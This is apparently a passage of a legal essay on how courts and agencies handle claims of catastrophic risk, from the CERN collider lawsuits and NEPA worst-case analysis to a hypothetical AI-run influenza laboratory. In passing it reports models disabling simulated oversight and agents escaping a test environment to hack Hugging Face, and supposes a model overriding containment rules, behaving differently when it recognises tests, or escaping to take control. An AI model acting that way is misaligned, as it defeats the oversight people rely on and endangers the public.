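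The plaintiffs sued CERN, the US Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and Fermilab, an American physics laboratory. They argued that the American agencies should have studied the environmental effects first, as the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires for a "major Federal action". They also cited the European precautionary principle, which Judge Helen Gillmor rejected at the hearing because it was not part of American law.

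Gillmor dismissed the case on 26 September 2008, about two weeks after the collider started up and a few days after it broke down. She found that the United States had contributed $531 million of the $5.84 billion construction cost, or about 9%, and had only a non-voting observer's seat on CERN's council. Earlier courts had found no major federal action in projects with federal shares of up to 10%, so she concluded that NEPA did not apply and that she had no jurisdiction. She did not decide whether the plaintiffs had standing. She recorded their theories and CERN's conclusion that there was "no basis for any concerns", but did not judge between them, and weighed only the evidence about funding and control. She wrote that Congress had not passed NEPA to let this scientific debate proceed in federal court.

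The government had also argued that Sancho's injury was not personal to him, because the collider could affect him only by destroying the entire world, according to Ashley Tan's account in a technology law journal. On appeal, a group of physicists that included two Nobel laureates filed a brief adding that the claim lacked a geographical connection to the United States, according to a summary by the Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009), although the destruction of the Earth would include the United States.

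The appeal ended in August 2010 with the Ninth Circuit's *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), a three-page memorandum that does not bind later courts. The judges did not adopt the argument about shared harm. They held that Wagner had alleged at most "potential adverse consequences", and that a speculative fear of future harm is not an injury. They also held that he would lose even if that fear were an injury, because the United States did not control the collider, and CERN, which did, had never been properly served with the lawsuit. An order against the American agencies therefore would not have stopped the collisions.

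The Ninth Circuit did not discuss the physics. It called the fear speculative in one sentence without explaining what would have made it credible, so the decision offers little guidance for an AI case. Developers will still cite it, but a claimant can distinguish it more easily on causation, because the companies that build frontier AI are mostly American and a U.S. court can order them to act.

### Germany and the size of the harm

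Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, the BVerfG (2010), gave the fullest treatment of the collider. A German citizen living in Zurich, about 220 kilometres from CERN, feared that the planet might have less than five years left. She wanted Germany, a member of CERN, to press for a cap on the collider's energy at a level that older machines had already reached safely. After the lower courts refused her an emergency order, she argued that Germany had violated its constitutional duty to protect her life, and would go on doing so until somebody disproved the danger by experiment.

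The court let her complain before the main case had finished, because if she was right, a final judgment would come too late. It also accepted much of her legal theory. It held that the greater the potential harm to life, the lower the probability at which the state must act. For an "apocalyptic" event, scientists must be able to rule out the harm for practical purposes. If experts seriously discuss such a possibility, or cannot fully exclude it, the state must take precautions and refrain from any dangerous activity in which it is taking part. This goes further than any of the American cases.

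She still lost. The court held that the size of the feared harm lowers the probability she must show but does not excuse her from showing a coherent way in which it could happen. Otherwise officials could not tell a warning that matters from a hypothetical prophecy, and anyone could block any experiment by inventing a disaster to suit it. The decision sets out what a complainant has to do:

- engage with the arguments that other scientists have already made against the warning, at a reasonable technical level;
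- avoid supporting assumptions that contradict the established knowledge of the field;
- describe a causal path that others can check independently, and not one made up for this experiment alone;
- offer more than general distrust of science or a demand that the state prove the warning false.

Her complaint relied on ideas such as an "atto-quasar", which by her own account nobody had published or worked out even in outline.

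The court examined the evidence more closely than either American court did, though it did not decide the physics. It reviewed how the government had reached its view, and observed that even the scientists who thought a disaster possible said only that nobody had refuted their models, while most scientists ruled out the premises of those models. The government could rely on the majority view after considering all the defensible science. A later German ruling rested directly on the safety evidence. According to Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says*, that court treated CERN's 2003 and 2008 safety reports as showing that the collider posed no hazard given the state of science at the time.

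The German test is more useful for AI than the Ninth Circuit's because a claimant can use it to see what a claim lacks. The German court contrasted the collider with its earlier nuclear power cases, in which everyone agreed that radioactivity kills and the dispute was over whether engineers could contain it. Like *Ethyl*, those cases fit an AI bioweapons claim better than a loss-of-control claim. But a loss-of-control claimant can at least start from the experiments in which models disabled simulated oversight, since other researchers can repeat them. A claim that some future system will kill everyone by a means nobody can now describe would probably fail for the same reason as the atto-quasar claim.

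### Suing in a state court

Cuniberti (2008), in *Jurisdiction to Prevent the End of the World*, pointed out that Gillmor had ruled only on the limits of a federal court, which left open whether an American state court could have heard the case. Article III does not bind state courts, and California's constitution has no equivalent clause, so a claimant's right to sue in California depends mostly on the law behind the claim.

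The nonprofits that want to freeze frontier AI development chose this route. They sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business (Nagle, 2026, *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*). The case, *Irreplaceable Education Fund v. Anthropic*, is in San Francisco Superior Court (Hetzscholdt, 2026, *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*). The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices (Claims Journal, 2026, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*).

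The main such law is the Unfair Competition Law. Until 2004, anyone could sue under it on behalf of the general public. Voters then approved Proposition 64, which requires a private plaintiff to have suffered an injury in fact and "lost money or property as a result of the unfair competition". For a claim about future catastrophe, this test can be harder to meet than Article III's. A person in imminent danger of death has an injury under Article III but may not have lost money or property. A firm that paid to repair its systems after an AI agent broke into them has lost money, but that loss supports a claim about break-ins better than a claim about extinction.

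Nonprofits have another way to qualify. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that an organisation loses money or property when it diverts staff time to counter a practice that threatens its existing mission, provided that the work is separate from the lawsuit. A group whose staff had helped hospitals prepare for AI-enabled attacks might therefore have standing in California, based on the kind of spending that *Clapper* disregarded. The US Supreme Court made the federal rule stricter still in 2024, when it held in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing". The attorney general and local prosecutors can sue under the Unfair Competition Law without having lost money or property, so they are again the safest plaintiffs.

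A developer sued in state court may try to move the case to federal court. If the plaintiffs turn out to lack federal standing, the federal judge generally has to send the case back rather than dismiss it. A developer who argues in federal court that the injury is too speculative may therefore only get the case returned to state court.

A plaintiff suing over a past event doesn't have to show that harm is imminent, but it still has to show that it was harmed itself. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, another nonprofit, sued OpenAI in the same court in September 2026, after the company's AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The group cites a new California law that stops a developer from arguing that its AI "autonomously caused the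 harm". But that law refers to harm "to the plaintiff", and the agents broke into Hugging Face's computers, not the nonprofit's.

### Necessity and the Stop AI trial

A criminal defendant does not need standing, and may be able to raise a feared catastrophe as an excuse for breaking the law. Members of Stop AI tried to do this in San Francisco. *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* (Levy, 2025) describes the group as seeking a permanent global ban on artificial superintelligence.

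On Saturday 22 February 2025, protesters chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's offices and sat in front of it. Police told them they could continue protesting on the public pavement a few feet away, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business* (2026). Wynd Kaufmyn and others refused to move, and officers cited them and cut the chain. Kaufmyn became the first member of the group to stand trial in the city.

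The necessity defence excuses a crime that prevents something worse. California's standard jury instruction, CALCRIM No. 3403, requires the defendant to prove six things, each more likely than not:

1. She acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to herself or someone else.
2. She had no adequate legal alternative.
3. Her acts did not create a greater danger than the one she avoided.
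4. She actually believed that the acts were necessary to prevent the harm.
5. A reasonable person would have believed so too.
6. She did not substantially contribute to the emergency.

Sincere belief in the danger is easy to show, and Kaufmyn could also cite the statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the worst case for AI is "lights out for all of us". But it is hard to call a danger an emergency when it might be years away, and the longer the delay, the more time there is to lobby, sue or vote. Blocking one company's front door on a Saturday would also barely affect its research or that of its rivals. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), the Ninth Circuit barred the necessity defence for protesters who break a law they do not object to, partly because they can always petition Congress. That ruling does not bind California's courts, but its reasoning would appeal to many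 trial judges.

A California judge has to put the necessity defence to the jury only if substantial evidence supports it. When the trial began, Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to argue it but did not yet have permission, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026). The court had quashed a subpoena for Altman's testimony the previous December, and Kaufmyn hoped to issue another. On 9 June 2026 the San Francisco District Attorney announced that the jury had convicted her of trespassing, interfering with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. She received 14 days in jail. In August, ynet's *הראשונה בעולם": בת 69 מחתה נגד בינה מלאכותית* (2026) reported that she was apparently the first person jailed for a protest specifically against AI development.

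It is unclear whether the judge let the jury consider the necessity defence, or what evidence of AI risk the jurors heard. ynet reported that they did not accept fear of AI as a justification for the offence, which may mean they considered the defence, but the prosecutor's statement does not mention it. If the judge excluded it, the jurors decided only whether Kaufmyn had blocked a door and refused to leave. If the judge allowed it, they could have accepted all her beliefs about AI and still convicted her because she could have protested from the pavement.

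## What an agency must study: the worst-case rule and its replacement

The collider plaintiffs relied on NEPA and lost because the United States had too small a part in the project. Where NEPA does apply, opponents of a dangerous project have less to prove than under most laws. They must show only that the agency approved the project without properly studying the danger, not that the danger is large enough to justify stopping it.

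Under NEPA, which took effect in 1970, a federal agency must write an environmental impact statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. The statement describes the expected effects and compares the proposal with alternatives, including doing nothing. The agency publishes a draft, takes comments, and publishes a final version before it decides. If the agency is unsure whether the effects would be significant, it can write a shorter environmental assessment first, and it does not have to write the full statement if it finds that they would not be.

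NEPA doesn't forbid any action, so an agency that has honestly described a terrible risk may still go ahead. A court can set aside the approval only if the study was inadequate, but the resulting delay is often what the challengers wanted.

NEPA originally contained no instructions for effects that nobody could predict. In 1973 the D.C. Circuit ordered the Atomic Energy Commission to write an impact statement on its research programme for breeder reactors, years before any commercial plant would exist. Judge Wright, who later wrote the *Ethyl* opinion, refused to let agencies dismiss all discussion of future effects as "crystal ball inquiry". In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA, issued a binding regulation on unpredictable effects.

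### The 1978 rule

The regulation, 40 CFR 1502.22, applied when an agency was studying a significant harm and lacked information about it. The agency had to work through four steps:

1. Disclose that the information was missing or that scientists were uncertain.
2. Obtain the information if it was essential to a reasoned choice among the alternatives and the cost was not exorbitant.
3. If the cost was exorbitant, or if the information was important and nobody knew how to get it, weigh the need for the project against the risk and severity of the harm.
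4. If it still wanted to proceed, include a worst-case analysis and indicate how probable or improbable the worst case was.

The Council gave the example of a power plant whose cooling system might suck in young fish. If nobody knew how many, the agency had to consider the loss of the whole fishery. It also had to describe some more likely, less drastic outcomes, so that readers would see a range.

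The rule required a worst-case analysis when an agency knew too little about a project's effects, regardless of how severe they might be. *The NEPA Worst Case Analysis Regulation* (Rosenbaum, 1984) gives the example of a dam whose collapse would be catastrophic. The Ninth Circuit thought the dam would have needed no worst-case analysis, because the agency already had enough data about a collapse to make a reasoned decision. A much milder project could need one if its effects were poorly understood. On that approach, the rule would have suited AI well, since so much of the dispute over AI harm is about effects nobody has measured.

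### A supertanker in Galveston Bay

The Army Corps of Engineers approved a port at Galveston, Texas, for supertankers of up to 320,000 deadweight tons, more than six times the average for tankers then using the bay. About 98% of the state's commercial fishing industry depended on fish that spent part of their lives in the bay. The Corps modelled an average oil spill for 24 hours, the longest period the science allowed, and concluded that "any" spill would have only a minor effect on the bay as a whole. The Sierra Club wanted to know what would happen if a supertanker lost its entire cargo.

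The trial judge considered that question guesswork, and the Corps argued that it need not study remote events. The Fifth Circuit rejected both positions in *Sierra Club v. Sigler* (1983), which was the first appeals court ruling on the rule, according to *CEQ's "Worst Case Analysis" Rule for EISs* (McChesney 1983). The judges pointed out that the regulation did not let an agency skip the analysis because a disaster was remote. The agency was to address remoteness at the end, by stating how improbable the disaster was and giving that its proper weight in the decision.

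The Sierra Club's witnesses had shown that projecting the spill past 24 hours need not be guesswork, because an analyst could work from what was known about the bay's tides and currents. The court required the projections to rest on this kind of information. But it held that they could not be given the same scrutiny as the rest of the statement, because they went beyond the established methods. The Corps could still issue the permits once it added the analysis.

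The worst-case rule worked about as well as it could in *Sigler*. Everyone agreed that a total cargo loss was possible and would be catastrophic, so the open questions were how likely it was and how far the damage would spread. The amount of oil the tanker could hold also limited the worst case. It is hard to identify a similar limit for some AI risks.

### Herbicides in Oregon

The federal Bureau of Land Management sprayed herbicides on Oregon forests to kill the undergrowth that competed with young conifers. Residents feared that the chemicals caused cancer. In 1983 the Ninth Circuit ordered a worst-case analysis, although the Bureau argued that serious health effects were very improbable. Rosenbaum notes that the uncertainty in Galveston was mainly about the size of the harm, while in Oregon it was about whether there would be any harm. The Justice Department complained to the Supreme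 Court that the Ninth Circuit had removed any requirement that an effect be probable enough to matter. The Court declined to hear the case.

The Bureau then wrote a worst-case analysis for its Eugene district, but assumed that a low enough dose of herbicide was safe, though scientists disagreed about whether a safe dose existed. In *Save Our Ecosystems v. Clark* (1984), the Ninth Circuit found the analysis inadequate and stopped all the spraying until the agencies complied. Courts ordinarily let an agency choose between two respectable scientific opinions, but as Rosenbaum explains, an agency writing a worst-case analysis had to adopt the more pessimistic one unless it was unreasonable.

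In an earlier ruling in the same case, the trial judge refused an emergency order against the spraying, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Save Our Ecosystems v. Watt* (1983). He found enough uncertainty about health effects to require a worst-case analysis, but too little evidence of danger to halt the programme while the parties argued over whether the analysis was adequate. Someone with thin evidence of an AI risk might likewise be entitled to a study but not to an injunction.

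A worst-case analysis could assume a serious harm without being alarming. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that, for a Forest Service plan in California, officials assumed that seven of 13 herbicides could cause cancer in humans. They also estimated that most residents and visitors would receive less than one ten-thousandth of the dose found harmful in laboratory studies. With that estimate, readers could judge how much to worry about the cancer risk.

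Agencies were slow to learn how to write worst-case analyses. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Oregon Envtl. Council v. Kunzman* (1985) reports that a judge rejected an analysis of gypsy moth spraying because it was too technical for the public to read. An addendum later fixed the problem. By 1988 the Ninth Circuit had approved a worst-case analysis by the Bureau, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Northwest Coalition for Alternatives to Pesticides v. Lyng* (1988). But the Council had already repealed the rule.

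### The argument over repeal

The Council first tried to narrow the rule in 1983, when it proposed guidance that would have excused agencies from analysing extremely unlikely events. Nicholas Yost, who had led the drafting of the original regulations and was the Council's general counsel from 1977 to 1981, attacked the proposal.

Yost (1983), in *Don't Gut Worst Case Analysis*, argued that a probability threshold would defeat the rule's purpose. No reasonable person would build a reactor with a 60% chance of melting down within ten years, so an agency needs a special method only for improbable disasters. He observed that nobody puts a nuclear plant in downtown Washington, despite the industry's good safety record, because of what could happen there. He also thought the rule's burden was small, because agencies wrote impact statements for fewer than 500 projects a year, few of which raised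 the issue, and courts had published fewer than five decisions on it in four years.

The Council withdrew the guidance, but in August 1985 it proposed to abolish worst-case analysis. It gave its reasons in the Federal Register (1985). It argued that the inquiry had no end, because anyone can make a worst case worse by adding another variable. It quoted Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people judge risk, who wrote that the rule had no link to the disciplines that deal with uncertainty and that "no one knows how to do a worst case analysis". It complained that lawsuits were forcing agencies to spend time on documents that decision-makers did not find useful. It also objected that the herbicide rulings made agencies discuss disasters for which the agencies saw no credible evidence, and that the rulings went beyond the "rule of reason", the courts' usual principle that NEPA requires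 only what is sensible and possible.

Rosenbaum (1985), in *Amending CEQ's Worst Case Analysis Rule*, replied that no court had required an agency to find the worst thing imaginable. He also defended looking beyond the available science. Someone travelling to Chicago without a weather forecast has no scientific evidence that it will rain, but would still consider taking an umbrella.

Slovic's criticism fits the rule's name better than its text, which also required some indication of probability. The lack of a stopping point is a more serious problem for AI. The amount of oil limits how bad a spill can be, but someone imagining a superhuman adversary can always give it another ability. Delaying a forest programme or an AI model is also a much greater burden than carrying Rosenbaum's umbrella.

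### The four duties of 1986

The Council published its final replacement in the Federal Register (1986). The agency still had to disclose missing information and obtain it if it was essential and not exorbitantly expensive. If the agency couldn't obtain it, the impact statement had to do four things:

1. State that the information was incomplete or unavailable.
2. Explain how the missing information was relevant to evaluating reasonably foreseeable significant harm.
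3. Summarise the existing credible scientific evidence relevant to that evaluation.
4. Evaluate the harm, using theoretical approaches or research methods that the scientific community generally accepts.

A catastrophe counted as "reasonably foreseeable" even if its probability was low, as long as the analysis was supported by credible scientific evidence, did not rest on "pure conjecture", and stayed within the rule of reason.

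The Council deliberately left the term "credible scientific evidence" broad. It expected agencies to rely on ordinary professional practices such as literature searches and peer review, and refused to prescribe a method that might soon go out of date. It also required agencies to disclose responsible opposing views that had scientific support. An agency could adopt the view it found most persuasive and no longer had to adopt the pessimistic one. The German court took a similar approach to the collider, requiring a warning to have a coherent scientific basis but not majority support.

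In its 1985 proposal, the Council had made scientific credibility the threshold for any analysis. Commenters objected, and the Council agreed that missing information should trigger the duties and that credibility should be the test for the evidence the agency then used. The final text does not fully do this, because the duties apply only to gaps in information about "reasonably foreseeable" harm, and a rare catastrophe is reasonably foreseeable only if credible evidence supports the analysis. An agency can therefore still argue that it had nothing to disclose.

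The replacement also dropped the duty to indicate how probable the catastrophe was. The Council only encouraged agencies to include a figure when it was reliable and would help readers. Dropping the duty was probably a mistake, because readers who learn of a possible disaster but not its likelihood can easily panic or ignore it. Even a wide range, with reasons for it, is more useful than no estimate.

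*Worst Case Analysis* (Masterman, 1989) recounts that the Ninth Circuit kept ordering worst-case analyses after the repeal because it believed NEPA itself required them. One of these cases concerned a proposed ski resort in Washington state's Methow Valley and its effects on a herd of mule deer. The Supreme Court reversed unanimously in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). Justice Stevens held that the worst-case requirement had come from the Council's regulation, and that the Council had been entitled to replace it. He wrote that NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action." The Court ruled less than six weeks after the Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and caused the kind of tanker disaster the Sierra Club had wanted the Corps to study.

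### Reactors and the "remote and speculative" line

*Methow Valley* ended the duty to describe the worst case, but agencies still had to study serious accidents. Courts excuse an agency from studying a risk only if the risk is "remote and speculative", meaning too improbable or unsupported to be worth studying. They developed most of this standard in disputes about nuclear power.

American regulators once labelled the worst reactor accidents "Class 9" and treated them as too improbable to analyse. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 made that position hard to defend. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began requiring studies of such accidents in 1980, but it did not always consider how to limit them.

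In *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC* (1989), the NRC had licensed a plant near Philadelphia without considering design changes that would reduce the damage from a severe accident. It relied on a general policy statement that existing plants posed no undue risk. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and New Jersey, held that a general statement was not enough. The NRC had never found that a severe accident at Limerick was remote and speculative, and the consequences would depend on the plant's design and on how many people lived around it. However, the court let the NRC leave out sabotage, because the challengers had not shown that anyone could assess that risk in a meaningful way. (How far to trust the studies behind nuclear accident estimates is a separate question, which arises when someone argues that a technology is safe.)

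Sabotage became a much bigger issue after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The NRC refused to study a terrorist attack on a store for used fuel at the Diablo Canyon plant in California. It argued that an attack was too far removed from its decision, that nobody could calculate the probability, that the challengers were demanding a worst-case analysis, and that a public document was the wrong place to discuss security. The Ninth Circuit rejected all four arguments in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2006). The court reasoned that the NRC could not call an attack remote and speculative while spending heavily to protect plants from terrorists. It also said that an agency can assess a risk in words when it has no number, and can keep sensitive details secret and still do the study. The NRC then wrote a further assessment, found no significant impact, and won when the challengers sued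 again.

The Third Circuit reached the opposite result in 2009, when New Jersey wanted the NRC to study an aircraft attack on the Oyster Creek plant before renewing its licence. The judges held that the renewal would not be a close enough cause of the damage from such an attack. Terrorists would have to commit a crime, and the government agencies responsible for stopping them would have to fail. The NRC had no authority over the airspace, and it had already concluded that sabotage would do no more damage than a severe accident from other causes.

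This disagreement matters for AI misuse. An agency in California that wanted to release a biology model would have trouble ignoring its possible use by terrorists, particularly if other officials were already spending money to prevent that. In New Jersey, the same agency could answer that a terrorist's crime broke the chain of causation. Neither court's reasoning would excuse an agency from studying a model that might cause harm without a criminal's help.

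*New York v. NRC* (2012) gives the clearest rule on small probabilities. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had concluded that nuclear plants could safely store used fuel on site for 60 years after their licences expired. The D.C. Circuit set the decision aside, partly because the NRC had dismissed fires in the storage pools as very unlikely without examining what a fire would do. It held that an agency must consider both the probability of a harmful event and its consequences. The agency may skip the consequences only if the event is so remote and speculative "as to reduce the effective probability of its occurrence to zero".

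So an agency can set a risk aside if it shows that the probability is effectively zero, or if it estimates both the probability and the consequences and shows that the combination is small. The NRC had done neither. The court also objected to the NRC's treatment of leaks from the pools, because past leaks having done little harm did not establish that future ones would be harmless. The NRC eventually produced a much fuller study, which the D.C. Circuit upheld in 2016.

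### What remains after 2025

Congress, the president and the Supreme Court have all narrowed NEPA since 2023. The 2023 amendments require impact statements to cover "reasonably foreseeable environmental effects", a phrase that courts and the Council had long used but the statute had not. When deciding whether it needs a full impact statement, an agency must do new research only if the research is essential to a reasoned choice and the cost and time are not unreasonable. An agency can decline research more easily under this test than under one that requires "exorbitant" cost.

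Congress also set a two-year deadline for impact statements and limited them to 150 pages, or 300 for extraordinarily complex projects. The page limit gives agencies a defensible reason to leave out unlikely disasters. The Council had long urged agencies to keep to similar lengths. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2025), a free-market legal group, agencies rarely did, because courts could always find something that deserved more detail and agencies wrote longer statements to protect themselves.

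In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 1977 order under which the Council had issued binding rules, and the Council removed its NEPA regulations that April. Until then, the regulations had included the 1986 test for catastrophes, renumbered and slightly reworded. Each agency now follows its own procedures, so a claimant has to check whether those procedures contain a similar test.

The Supreme Court's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) probably matters more than either change. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin, after writing an impact statement of about 3,600 pages. The D.C. Circuit set the approval aside because the board had not fully studied the extra drilling in Utah and refining on the Gulf Coast. All eight justices who took part voted to reverse. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for five of them,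 told courts to give agencies "substantial deference" on what to study and in how much detail. He held that an agency need not study even the foreseeable effects of separate projects. A gap in a statement does not necessarily require a court to set aside the approval, at least without reason to think that the agency might have rejected the project after filling the gap.

An agency still has a modest duty to study reasonably foreseeable environmental effects, and nothing in *Seven County* makes an accident at the project itself a "separate project". The requirement in *New York v. NRC* to consider both probability and consequences was based on the statute, so it still applies now that the Council's regulations are gone. An agency can still lose if it approves a hazardous facility without mentioning a serious accident, but two pages of reasoned discussion will usually be enough, even if the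 judges would have preferred a much longer analysis.

### Could NEPA reach AI?

NEPA does not require agencies to study most frontier AI, because it applies only to federal actions. A private company needs no federal licence to train or release a model. Since 2023 the statute has expressly excluded private projects in which the government has little or no involvement and cannot control the outcome. If Congress required developers to obtain a federal licence, granting each licence could become a federal action, though Congress could exempt it from NEPA.

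The harm must also come through the physical environment. After the accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC considered letting the plant's undamaged reactor restart. A residents' group argued that the NRC first had to study the psychological harm to people who lived nearby in fear of another accident. In *Metropolitan Edison v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983), the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It required a "reasonably close causal relationship" between a change in the physical environment and the effect, and held that a risk of an accident is not such a change. In a footnote that Yost quotes, the Court called the effects of an actual accident "an entirely different case."

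NEPA therefore does not cover fear of AI. It also does not cover lost jobs or political manipulation unless they result from a physical change. An epidemic or a toxic cloud from a chemical plant after a cyberattack would qualify, but the claimant would still have to show that the event is closely connected to the federal decision.

That connection is weak for data centres, the most obvious subject of federal action involving AI. An agency that leases land for one has to study its noise, water use and power supply, but probably not what a model trained there might do years later. The developer could train the same model elsewhere, and the agency may have no authority over models. In *Department of Transportation v. Public Citizen* (2004), the Supreme Court held that an agency need not study effects it has no legal power to prevent. Under *Seven County*, the agency could also argue that a model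 is a separate project from the building that houses its chips.

A claim is much stronger when an agency builds, runs or authorises the dangerous system itself. The D.C. Circuit set a useful precedent in 1985, after the National Institutes of Health approved the first deliberate outdoor release of genetically engineered bacteria, which scientists wanted to spray on crops to reduce frost damage. Judge Wright found that the agency had barely considered whether the bacteria would spread beyond the test site, and the court stopped the experiment until the agency had studied that question. Nobody had shown that the bacteria were dangerous, and there were no earlier releases of that kind from which to calculate a risk. Courts deferred less to agencies in 1985, but the agency's basic failure was to skip an obvious question, and even *Seven County* does not excuse that.

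### The four duties applied to an AI-run laboratory

Suppose the Department of Energy wants an AI model to run influenza experiments at one of its national laboratories. The model would choose each experiment and operate the equipment for 10,000 runs a year, with no technician approving individual runs. Critics fear that it would override a containment rule to finish an experiment and let a dangerous strain escape. In 4,000 simulated runs, the model overrode a rule three times.

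This claim avoids the obstacles above because the Department controls the project, the harm begins when a virus enters the physical environment, and no criminal has to act for it to occur. The 1986 duties no longer bind the Department unless its own procedures repeat them, but they are still a good outline for an honest study.

| Duty | Good entry | Evasive entry |
|---|---|---|
| State what is missing | Nobody knows how often the model would override a rule in real experiments. The simulations may understate the rate, because the model may have recognised them as tests. | AI behaviour involves some uncertainty. |
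| Explain why it matters | If the Department expected more than one override a year, it would choose the alternative in which a technician approves every run. | The missing information would not affect the decision. |
| Summarise the credible evidence | The entry reports the three overrides, published experiments in which other models disabled simulated oversight, and the opposing view of safety engineers that physical barriers would contain any mistake. | The developer states that the model passed its safety tests. |
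| Evaluate the harm | Three overrides in 4,000 runs imply 7.5 a year. If the barriers fail in one override out of 1,000, a virus would escape about once in 130 years. The entry then estimates the illness and deaths from escapes ranging from one infected worker to an epidemic. | An escape is remote and speculative, so no further analysis is necessary. |

The least reliable number in the good entry is the failure rate of the barriers. If engineers derived it from human mistakes, it may not hold for a model that also controls the doors and ventilation and could defeat several barriers at once. A careful author would explain this and repeat the calculation with a higher failure rate. For example, if the barriers failed in one override out of ten, a virus would escape about every 16 months.

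Under the 1978 rule, as the Ninth Circuit applied it, the Department would have had to use the worse figure unless that figure was unreasonable. Under the 1986 rule it could disclose both and rely on the better one, and after *Seven County* a court would probably accept that choice. But even the better figure gives 7.5 expected overrides a year, well above the level at which the Department wrote that it would prefer a technician. NEPA would not require the Department to hire one, but the Department would have to explain why it had ignored its own criterion. Without a good explanation, a court could set aside the approval as arbitrary.

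Critics might also want the study to cover the possibility that the model escapes the laboratory's computers and eventually takes control of human affairs. The 1986 test does not exclude this just because it has never happened, since an agency may use accepted theory as well as data. But the critics would need credible evidence for each step from this laboratory to that outcome, including how the model would get out and what it could do afterwards. A general argument about superintelligence would probably count as conjecture about this project, even if many experts took it seriously as a forecast about AI.

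The evasive version would be vulnerable under *New York v. NRC*. With three overrides on record, the Department could not plausibly claim that the probability of an escape was effectively zero, so it would have to examine the consequences. Its best argument to the judge would be that it would have approved the laboratory anyway.

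## Which expert opinions on AI catastrophe a court may admit

Experts supply almost all the evidence in a claim about AI catastrophe. Ordinary witnesses testify mainly about what they have seen or heard, and nobody has seen such a catastrophe, but experts can give opinions about what might happen. Under NEPA, the agency picks its own experts and courts mostly defer to its choice. In a trial, each side hires its own experts, and the judge decides whether their opinions are admissible. Excluding a claimant's only expert on a disputed danger can end the case, because the claimant usually has no other evidence of that danger to present to a jury.

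### From general acceptance to reliability

For most of the twentieth century, American judges largely let scientists decide which scientific evidence was sound enough to admit. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), the D.C. Circuit refused to let a murder defendant rely on an early lie detector, which measured his blood pressure, because the technique had not won "general acceptance" in its field. This test spares judges from assessing the science, but it excludes sound new work until the field accepts it. It is also hard to apply when people disagree about which field is relevant, as they might with AI catastrophe, which machine-learning researchers and professional forecasters could both claim as their subject.

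The Supreme Court abandoned the *Frye* test for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Two families blamed birth defects on Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. The lower courts excluded their experts, who relied on animal tests and a new analysis of earlier human studies, because scientists did not generally accept that approach. The Supreme Court held that the judge must instead check whether expert testimony is relevant and reliable. It suggested five factors: whether the theory is testable, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the technique errs, whether standards control its use, and whether the field accepts it. The Ninth Circuit then applied the new test and excluded the families' experts again.

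In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician with lung cancer blamed PCBs, toxic chemicals in the transformers he worked on. His experts relied partly on a study in which researchers injected infant mice with massive doses. The Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of their opinions and said that a judge may find "too great an analytical gap" between an expert's data and conclusion. The expert's assurance cannot fill that gap. An AI expert would have a similar problem using laboratory tests in which models disabled simulated oversight to predict that released models will seize control.

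*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the judge's duty to every kind of expert, including an engineer who had examined a burst tyre and concluded from experience that it was defective. The Court let judges decide which of the *Daubert* factors suit a particular field. This matters for AI because a forecast of a new kind of event could never satisfy all five factors.

The U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023) now contains the federal test. Whoever offers a qualified expert must show the judge that it is more likely than not that:

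- the expert's specialised knowledge will help the judge or jury to understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact;
- the testimony is based on sufficient facts or data;
- it is the product of reliable principles and methods;
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

The words "more likely than not" entered Rule 702 in December 2023 because many judges had been admitting expert opinions with a doubtful basis and leaving the jury to discount them. The committee that drafted the amendment also wanted to stop experts from claiming more than their methods could support, a particular worry in forensic science. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* recounts that Eric Lander, then co-chair of a review of forensic testimony for a council of presidential science advisers, asked whether the committee could "change a comma" in the rule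 as an excuse to attach a long note on reliability.

The standard of proof in Rule 702 applies to the reliability of an expert's opinion, so a court can admit an opinion about a very improbable catastrophe. If an expert puts the risk at 0.5%, her side must satisfy the judge that her basis and method are probably reliable, but doesn't have to show at this stage that 0.5% is correct. The drafting committee's notes in the U.S. Code quote an appeals court's statement that reliability "is lower than the merits standard of correctness", and add that a court can admit testimony from two experts who contradict each other.

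The Ninth Circuit applied the test strictly in a case about the weedkiller Roundup. Peter Engilis had sprayed it at his Florida homes for 25 years and developed a blood cancer. His expert, an oncologist, listed the possible causes and eliminated all but Roundup, which is an accepted method. He eliminated obesity because a fact sheet described Engilis as "negative" for it. Under questioning, he conceded that he could not say whether Engilis was obese, and then said that in his clinical experience obesity did not cause this cancer, although some medical literature reports a link. In *Engilis v. Monsanto Company*, Judge Morgan Christen (2025) held that the trial judge could exclude the opinion, and Engilis lost without a trial. She wrote that Rule 702 contains no presumption in favour of admission.

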